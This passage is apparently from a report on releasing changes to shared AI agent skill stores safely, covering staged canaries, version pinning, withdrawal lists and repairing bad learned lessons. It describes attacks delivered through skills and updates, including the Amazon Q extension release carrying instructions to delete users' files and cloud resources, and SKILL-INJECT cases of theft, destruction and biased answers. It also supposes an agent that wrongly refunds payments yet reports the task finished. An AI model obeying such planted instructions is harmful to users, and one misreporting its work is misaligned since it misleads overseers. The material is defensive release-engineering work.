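6. Somebody asks about a duplicate payment, and the agent reads the new rule. This is the trigger.
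7. The agent refunds a legitimate payment. A spending limit or a person's approval could prevent this.
8. If the agent can write to the store, it may record that monthly payments are often duplicates. A reviewer could check the new lesson before other agents see it.

The update can spread through an office in a day or two as people start new sessions. This delay gives little protection unless somebody checks the first refunds.

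Anthropic also offers business customers an optional security scan. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, the scan looks for hidden code, attempts to send data to outsiders, and instructions that interfere with Claude's safeguards. An uploaded skill stays blocked until its scan finishes. The refund rule would probably pass, because it contains nothing malicious. Anthropic says the scan does not cover skills uploaded through the API, or those an organisation already had when it turned scanning on.

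### Accidents that affected many agents

The closest known parallel to a bad signature file involved Claude Code's changelog, the list of changes in each version. Claude Code downloaded the changelog and read the version numbers in its headings at startup. When Anthropic released version 2.1.0 on 7 January 2026, the new heading included the date. Claude Code crashed because it could read "2.0.76" but not "2.1.0 (2026-01-07)".

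Older versions read the same online file, so people who had not upgraded could not start new sessions either, and pinning the program would not have protected them. Anthropic removed the date about two hours later. A commenter on sneilan1's Hacker News discussion *Claude Code CLI was broken* pointed out that starting the new version in a test might not have revealed the fault, because the test would have downloaded the old changelog, which still worked.

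Other accidents came from the program itself. On 25 April 2026, version 2.1.120 of Claude Code crashed when users resumed an earlier session. Pingoru's *Claude Code v2.1.120 Crashes on Startup* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, says that automatic updating would return affected users to version 2.1.119. When the Claude desktop app would not open for some users in February, Anthropic's *Claude Desktop failing to open for some users* (2026) instead told them to download a new version themselves.

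Claude Code's plugin marketplaces are closer to a skill store. A marketplace failed to load if even one entry used a source format that Claude Code did not recognise, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.120*. Adding one new kind of entry could therefore have hidden the whole catalogue from users of older versions. Anthropic changed the program to show the unrecognised entry and ask users to update if they try to install it.

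### Attacks through the same route

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a programming assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. These were instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon distributed them in an ordinary release. AWS said a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, and it released a clean version, 1.85.0.

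Unlike the changelog failure, this was an attack, but both arrived through the official update channel. Security scans and tighter control over who can edit the code help against attackers, but less against a well-meaning employee who writes a bad refund rule. Only a test of the results is likely to catch that kind of mistake.

*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* lists SKILL-INJECT, a test of attacks on skills that combines malicious instructions with 23 skills in 202 cases. The attacks include stealing data, destroying it and biasing the agent's answers.

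No fleet-wide failure of a store of agent-written lessons appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that such stores are safe, because they are new and their failures may be hard to notice. The incidents above show that one remote file or release can affect many agents at once, but none involved a learned lesson.

### Do skills improve results?

Good skills help agents considerably on average. In the SkillsBench experiment, Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that connects the model to its tools and skills. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills chosen for the task, and automatic tests checked the results.

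Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On one task, replaying stored model computations, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

These results probably overstate the benefit of an ordinary skill. The researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they reviewed the skills carefully. Most of the two million public skills have had no such review. The agents with skills also had more text to work from, and the experiment did not test the effect of adding irrelevant text of the same length.

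Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task, which could easily be chance. Averaging over 18 combinations could also hide a larger drop in one of them. Li and colleagues found better evidence of harm in records of the agents' work. Some skills prescribed an unnecessarily complicated method, replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen, or had the agent use a tool it could not fix when something went wrong.

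Success rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points, and very comprehensive ones by 0.7. Conflicting instructions may partly explain the smaller gains. The comparison by number of skills is between different tasks, so it does not show that adding a fourth skill to a particular task would reduce the benefit.

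Agents did worse with skills they wrote for themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues asked agents in three combinations to write skills for each task and then use them, and success rates fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing instead of solving the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. The agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, so lessons drawn from completed work might work better.

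### The same skill with another model

A skill's benefit depends on the model and the harness. The table gives success rates for five of the SkillsBench combinations.

| Harness and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
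| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |

The gain was smaller with the newer Claude model and larger with the newer MiniMax model. Each percentage comes from 261 attempts, so differences of a few points between the gains may be due to chance. Even so, a company cannot assume that a skill tested with one model will be equally useful with its successor.

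There is little direct evidence that skills get worse after a model change. AiNews' *Anthropic Introduces Built-In Evaluation and Benchmarking for Claude Agent Skills* warns that skills can degrade silently as models change, and reports that Anthropic has added tests and side-by-side comparisons to its tool for writing skills. The article gives a reason to test skills but does not measure how often they fail.

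The existing tests also have limits. SWE-Skills-Bench, another test in the survey, compares agents with and without 49 public programming skills on about 565 tasks. It uses fixed copies of real programs, so the comparison is fairer, but the test cannot show when a skill becomes outdated as a program changes. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on improving skills automatically, warns that SkillsBench has changed. Of the 87 tasks in the paper, 79 are also among the 86 used by an earlier method, and some of these shared tasks have new instructions or skills. A higher score in a later paper may therefore partly reflect changes to the test.

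### How far the comparison with signature files holds

Antivirus signatures and skills are both data that control what installed software does. One organisation can edit either and send it to a whole fleet, often without releasing a new program. Either can pass a file-format check and still cause harm. In these respects, the refund rule resembles McAfee's faulty signature of 2010.

A bad skill is less likely to disable every machine at once. Only agents with a matching task read its instructions, and an agent may notice that they make no sense. The computers usually keep running, so the company can send a correction instead of repairing each one by hand, as McAfee's customers had to.

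But a bad skill can be much harder to detect. Testing on one PC with an affected version of Windows would have reproduced McAfee's fault, while a skill may work with one model and fail with another, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent that wrongly refunds a legitimate payment can also still report that it finished the task, so a count of crashes or completed tasks would not reveal the mistake.

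Suppose a fleet handles 10,000 tasks a day, and 2% of them use a certain skill. An edit lowers that skill's success rate from 80% to 75%, and a canary group of 5% of the agents receives it first. The canary group would use the skill only ten times a day. To detect the drop by the same standard as for hosted models, the company would need about 600 canary results, which would take two months to collect, even with plenty of results from the old version for comparison.

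The damage may also be harder to repair. After Defender deleted shortcuts in 2023, Microsoft could write one script to recreate many of them because the damage followed a pattern. Agents using a bad skill may have issued refunds, sent emails and changed customers' records in thousands of different ways. Restoring the old skill doesn't reverse these actions, and some, such as sending a confidential email, can't be undone.

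Agents can also write new lessons based on their own mistakes, whereas antivirus software does not normally generate new signatures this way. If one agent records that monthly payments are often duplicates, others may follow that lesson even after somebody corrects the refund skill, and may then record more examples that seem to confirm it. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when its models' habit of mentioning goblins survived in text used to train later models. To remove a bad lesson completely, a company would also have to find the lessons that agents derived from it.

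## How could a shared skill store release changes safely?

A skill store could borrow most of its release procedure from the operators of other fleets. The table lists seven steps and a failure each one addresses. "Inference" marks steps that work for other kinds of update but appear to have no published test on a shared skill store.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Status for skills |
|---|---|---|
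| Save each release as an unchangeable numbered version | Azure Front Door overwrote its last known good version | Available in products |
| Load it with the same program that agents use | CrowdStrike's validator approved a file that crashed the sensor | Partly tested |
| Compare old and new versions on stored tasks | McAfee's tests did not include a suitable PC | Tested in papers |
| Give it to a canary that covers every model, tool set and kind of task | AVG's error affected only some language editions of Windows | Inference |
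| Wait for a set number of uses | Nothing triggered Google's latent defect during its rollout | Inference |
| Release it to larger groups in turn | CrowdStrike sent its file to every customer at once | In production for one agent's prompts |
| Keep the old version if the new one will not load | Cloudflare's oversized file crashed its proxy | Tested in one product |

### Saving and loading a version

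Suppose the refund skill is at version 12, and its author wants to remove the words "on the same day". The store saves the edited text as version 13 and never changes that version, so any further edit becomes version 14. According to Anthropic's *Versions*, each skill version in the Claude API has an identifier that developers can pin. According to OpenAI's *Skills*, developers can change a skill's default version, so they can roll back by setting the default to version 12.

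Keeping the old text matters because a rewritten copy may behave differently. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, edited the prompt of an airline customer-service agent, undid the edit and counted how many test tasks had the same outcome as before. Restoring the saved prompt gave the same outcome on 95% of tasks, which matches the agreement between two runs of an unchanged agent. When no copy existed and a model had to write the undo, agreement was 16 percentage points lower. They did not test skills, but a skill is also text that the model reads.

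The store must also serve two versions at once. The research system in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) keeps old versions on disk but loads only the newest, so it could not try a new version on a few agents while the rest stayed on the old one. A frozen version should include copies of any web pages the skill reads, to avoid a repeat of Claude Code's changelog crash.

Next, the store loads version 13 in every release of the agents' own program that is still in use. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, tested part of this step in Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research. When somebody approved a badly formed skill, Hermes rejected the file and kept the current version. But for complete rewrites, the approval screen showed the same failed preview for good and bad files. Approving a good file still installed it, so a reviewer could approve a change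 without seeing it.

Agents should fail stale in the same way. If one of them cannot load version 13, it keeps version 12 and raises an alert.

### Trials on stored tasks

The faulty refund rule would load normally, so the store has to test both the old and new versions on the same past payments, for which the right decision is known. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about company filings, allows a skill to be released only if it improves results on the tasks it is meant to fix and no correct answer in a protected set becomes wrong. A protected set for refunds would include ordinary monthly subscriptions, which the new rule would get wrong. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026), which draws on a production system, recommends including cases with missing and out-of-date data.

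The zero-regression rule is too strict when answers vary by chance. If an unchanged agent gets each of 100 protected tasks right 99% of the time, it will fail at least one in about 63% of runs of the full set. Running each task several times separates chance failures from repeatable ones.

Chance can also make a useless change look good. *AskALCF* (2026), on a support agent for supercomputer users, warns that small prompt changes can produce apparent gains that do not replicate. A test of a research system for sharing skills seems to illustrate this. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night, a model proposed skill changes from the day's records, ran the old and new versions on relevant tasks and judged which did better. Scores rose by 6 to 12 percentage points in the four categories reported. But the entire rise in the safety category,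 from 24% to 32%, came after a night on which the skills had not changed.

Ma and colleagues argue that the shared skills cannot get worse because the system accepts only improvements, but this is true only if the judge never makes a mistake. The system also sends accepted skills to every agent the next day, with no canary release to a few agents first, so a mistake would reach all of them.

A judge can fail without an error message. Wang and Qi found that a model used on their own company's platform to score training data gave the same score at every level of imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations, although it was instructed to penalise imbalance. Their remedy is to remove the property the judge is supposed to measure and see whether the score changes. For the refund skill, a tester could show the judge a case in which the agent refunded a legitimate monthly payment and confirm that the judge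 fails the agent.

Checking the payment records is better than relying on a judge. The food-delivery company Meituan does something similar when it updates the model behind its customer-service agent. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that checks whether a refund actually took place, whatever the agent said. Meituan builds the test from its latest policy, then freezes it. A new model must do at least as well overall on this test as the current one, then pass an online comparison and get a person's approval.

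The person or model that writes a skill should not see the final test tasks. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that once someone uses a test result to revise a change, the same tasks no longer provide independent evidence about it. He also recommends comparing each release's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. If each release may be one point worse than the last, ten releases can lose ten points. Lonkar has not tried his procedure on a real agent.

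Skills can also interfere with one another. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), 70 of 72 skills would have passed if tested alone, but every pair interfered when a model had to apply both in one call. Those skills were trained into the model's weights, so the result may not carry over to written instructions. It is still a good reason to test skills in combination if agents often load them together. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, because 100 skills make 9,900 ordered pairs.

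### Choosing the canary

Authors often write a skill for one agent, such as Claude, and later adapt it to other models, according to *From Registry to Repository* (2026). A canary should therefore include every model, tool set and kind of task in the fleet. Three models, four tool sets and five kinds of task make 60 groups, too many for any store to measure a small decline in each, but a complete failure shows quickly. If a skill normally succeeds 80% of the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. Five uses in each group, or 300 in total, would reveal a version that never works with one of the models.

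The store also needs a record of which version each agent used. Xia and colleagues examined the documentation of eight agent products in October 2026. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex recorded the name of the skill but not its version, while GitHub's Copilot CLI kept the text it had loaded. If an agent records only the name, the store must log which version it sent to each agent so that people can compare the canary with the rest of the fleet.

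LinkedIn's customer-support agent is the closest production example. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company releases new prompts and search settings only after regression checks and a staged rollout, and can return to an earlier version. It first tries new methods in new services with little traffic. In a two-week randomised trial, the share of questions that users resolved without a human agent was 9.0 percentage points higher with the system than with its predecessor. Because the trial compared whole systems, it does not show how many faults the staged rollout caught.

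### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 agents each do 20 tasks a day and use one skill in 5% of them. A new version lowers the skill's success rate from 80% to 70%. Detecting this drop takes about 290 uses of each version, according to the formula used earlier for hosted models.

- **Whole fleet:** 10,000 × 20 × 5% = 10,000 uses a day.
- **Canary of 1%:** 100 uses a day, so 290 uses take about three days.
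- **Cost with the canary:** 290 × 10% = about 30 extra failures.
- **Cost if every agent had the new version for those three days:** 30,000 × 10% = about 3,000 extra failures.

The rest of the fleet uses the old version far more than 290 times. If the company scores all of those uses, it needs about 165 canary uses, which it can collect in less than two days.

The calculation assumes that the canary's tasks resemble everyone else's, that one use does not affect another, and that somebody scores each use correctly on the same day. Scoring often takes longer than that. If a wrong refund is discovered only when the customer complains two weeks later, the canary will have caused another 140 failures by then. The calculation also assumes that the company checks the results only once, at the end; daily checks would need a sequential test. Even then, the canary would miss one such fault in five,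 so the company should keep measuring at the next stage, where a 10% group supplies 290 uses in about seven hours.

A smaller decline or a rarer skill quickly makes this method impractical:

| Share of tasks that use the skill | Fall in success rate | Uses needed | Time with a 1% canary |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 80% to 70% | 290 | 3 days |
| 5% | 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 11 days |
| 5% | 80% to 78% | 6,500 | 65 days |
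| 0.5% | 80% to 70% | 290 | 29 days |
| 0.05% | 80% to 70% | 290 | 290 days |

The store should therefore measure bake time in uses. With a three-day wait, it would approve the rarest skill in the table after about three uses.

For that skill, the store could give the new version to half the agents. Each version would then get 50 uses a day, and the comparison would take about six days. A faulty version would still cause only about 30 extra failures, because that number depends on how often agents use it, not on how many have it installed. That may be acceptable for a skill that formats reports, but for one that prepares annual accounts, a person should check each of the first results.

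### Withdrawing a skill

Some bad versions will pass every check, so the store also needs a way to disable them after release. It could publish a *withdrawal list*, a small file of versions that agents must not use. Each entry would contain the skill's name and version, a code calculated from its exact text so that renamed copies also match, and what agents should use instead. This design is inferred from software-update systems.

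The replacement for a withdrawn skill deserves thought in advance, since good skills raise success rates and removing one may leave agents worse at the task. When a faulty search index at LinkedIn would take hours to rebuild, engineers could redirect queries to content they knew was safe. Wang and colleagues report that this cut recovery from hours to minutes.

The store would sign the list so that agents could detect a forgery. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, describes attackers who keep sending an old file that was once valid. A signature would not stop this, so the list also needs an expiry time and a version number that only increases. An attacker who gained the power to issue lists could raise that number so far that later genuine lists looked out of date, so the owner needs a secure way to reset it.

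*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that agents reject older signed versions of a skill once they have seen a newer one. Under that rule, to roll back a faulty version 13, the store would have to publish the text of version 12 again as version 14.

Agents could fetch the list at the start of each session, every five minutes after that, and before any action they cannot undo. For 10,000 agents, the five-minute checks come to about 33 requests a second if the agents space them randomly. In the worked example, the whole fleet uses the skill about 35 times in five minutes, so further harm would be limited even if the fault occurred in every use.

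An agent that goes offline can use its last list until the list expires, perhaps after an hour. After that, the agent could still read files and write drafts, but should hold back payments, deletions and messages to customers.

An agent in the middle of a task is harder to deal with, because deleting the skill file does not remove the withdrawn instructions from the text the model is already reading. Metere lists removing loaded skills after their signer loses authorisation as an open problem. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a program that applies skill edits only between turns, which suggests a workable rule. The agent finishes its current step, stops before the next one, and hands the task to a new session without the old instructions. For example, if it has refunded three of five payments, it does not start the fourth, and somebody checks the first three.

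Withdrawing a version also does not undo the results it has already produced. In Wang and Qi's experiments, live changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond normal variation, and restoring the old prompt could not reverse those outcomes. The store should therefore be able to list every use of a withdrawn version.

Operators can test the switch each month by withdrawing a harmless practice skill and timing how long it takes for 99% of agents to stop using it. The drill should include offline agents, agents in the middle of a task, an expired list and a list with a bad signature.

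### Limiting the spread

Narrow permissions limit what a bad skill can do. The refund skill might be allowed to refund at most 20 payments a day, up to $50 each, with a person approving anything above that. The program that runs the agent has to enforce these limits, because the skill file usually cannot. A skill's header can list tools, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that in at least one major agent this only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves all others available. In Deep Agents, another agent program, Xia and colleagues tested a skill whose header listed only a file-reading tool, and a shell command still overwrote a protected file. Requiring approval for each shell command prevented this.

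Giving each team its own store limits how many agents receive a change. If the fleet in the worked example had ten equal stores, a bad edit in one would reach at most 1,000 agents. But a 1% canary in that store would get only ten uses a day, so it would take 29 days. Teams can avoid some of this delay by sharing test results while keeping control of their own releases.

A cap on changes protects against runaway automation. Suppose a store holds 500 skills and allows at most five to change or disappear in an hour. A cleanup job that treated an empty filter as "all", as Cloudflare's did in February 2026, would remove five skills before the store blocked it. The store should also keep deleted skills recoverable for some weeks. It also needs an hourly limit on how many agents receive new content, because a bad edit to one popular skill counts as a single change. Research systems have simpler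 limits. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* restricts how quickly a model can propose skills and allows 50 active skills. These limits are meant to keep the library manageable, and nobody appears to have tested them against a runaway job.

### Undoing a learned lesson

If a store withdraws a lesson that an agent wrote, such as the one about monthly payments, any lessons derived from it stay in use, and their number can grow quickly. Suppose a store has 1,000 lessons, one of them wrong, and agents read five at random whenever they write a new one. If reading the wrong lesson, or one derived from it, always makes the new one wrong, about 30 of the new lessons will be wrong by the time the store has doubled in size. Real agents would not copy every mistake, but they do not choose lessons at random either, and a popular wrong lesson would spread faster.

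The store has to record the task each lesson came from, the lessons and skill versions the agent had read, and the evidence for the lesson. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) traces this idea to *truth maintenance systems*, programs that store the reason for each belief and withdraw the belief when the reason fails. The method in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a bad source before repairing any of it. In their tests, systems without this kind of repair exposed agents to between 69.8% and 94.3% of the invalid material. The method reduced this to zero if the store had recorded every influence.

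That condition is hard to meet because, as *MemTX* (2026) puts it, "a derivation never written down is never repaired". The system it describes sorts the consequences of a bad belief by type. If an agent issued a refund because it wrongly believed the customer was due one, the system withdraws the belief, sets aside any summary based on it and marks the refund as an effect it cannot reverse.

Withdrawing every descendant also removes some good lessons. While working on a mistaken refund, an agent might record that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval, a rule that company policy independently confirms. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps such items if they have other support. On 150 test cases, the method corrected the failed answer in 85.3%, against 77.3% for the best alternative, which asked a model to judge what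 needed repair. But the original failure later recurred in 26.6% of cases, against 12.1% for the alternative. The method kept an item if it had one unaffected source, even if that source supported only part of what the item said. For lessons that control payments, a store should probably withdraw too much and let people restore the sound lessons.

Preventing the spread is easier than repairing the damage. A lesson can stay with the agent or team that wrote it until it has passed the same trials as a skill. But the research systems compared in *Designer-RSI* (2026) include one that adds lessons to its memory without checking them and another that saves a skill after a single successful run. Repair has also had little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery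 succeeded after corruption.

### Is the delay worth it?

Staging also delays good changes. If the new version in the worked example had raised success from 70% to 80%, the other agents would have completed about 3,000 fewer tasks successfully during three days on a 1% canary. That equals the harm the canary prevents when the version is bad, so a slow canary is hard to justify if most changes are improvements and mistakes are easy to correct.

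The best response is to widen the canary sooner. After a short 1% stage to catch severe faults, the store could give the new version to half the agents. Each version would reach 290 uses in about an hour and a half, and the test would cause about 30 failures whichever version was better. This works only if the uses are scored equally fast. If results take a day, half the fleet would use a bad version a total of 5,000 times before anyone knew. Skills that send money or delete data should therefore stay at 1% longer, where a mistake affects fewer people.

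Small stores produce results too slowly to reveal a problem quickly. A company with ten such agents uses the skill ten times a day, so even an equal split between versions would take about two months to reveal the same fall. The company can rely more on stored tasks, which it can run at any time. If the two versions' results differ on 20% of tasks, about 150 stored tasks will be enough. Ten agents also cannot do much damage in a day, so a person can realistically check the first few dozen results.

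Pinned skills go out of date. A pinned refund skill, for example, would keep applying last year's policy. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) discusses how a skill can become redundant or invalid as its environment changes. The store can give each pin a review date and rerun the stored tasks whenever the model, tools or policy change. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) similarly proposes retesting a skill when its results drift. A failed test should alert the skill's owner and start a new release. If the outdated skill can move money, agents should also stop using it for payments until the new version is ready.
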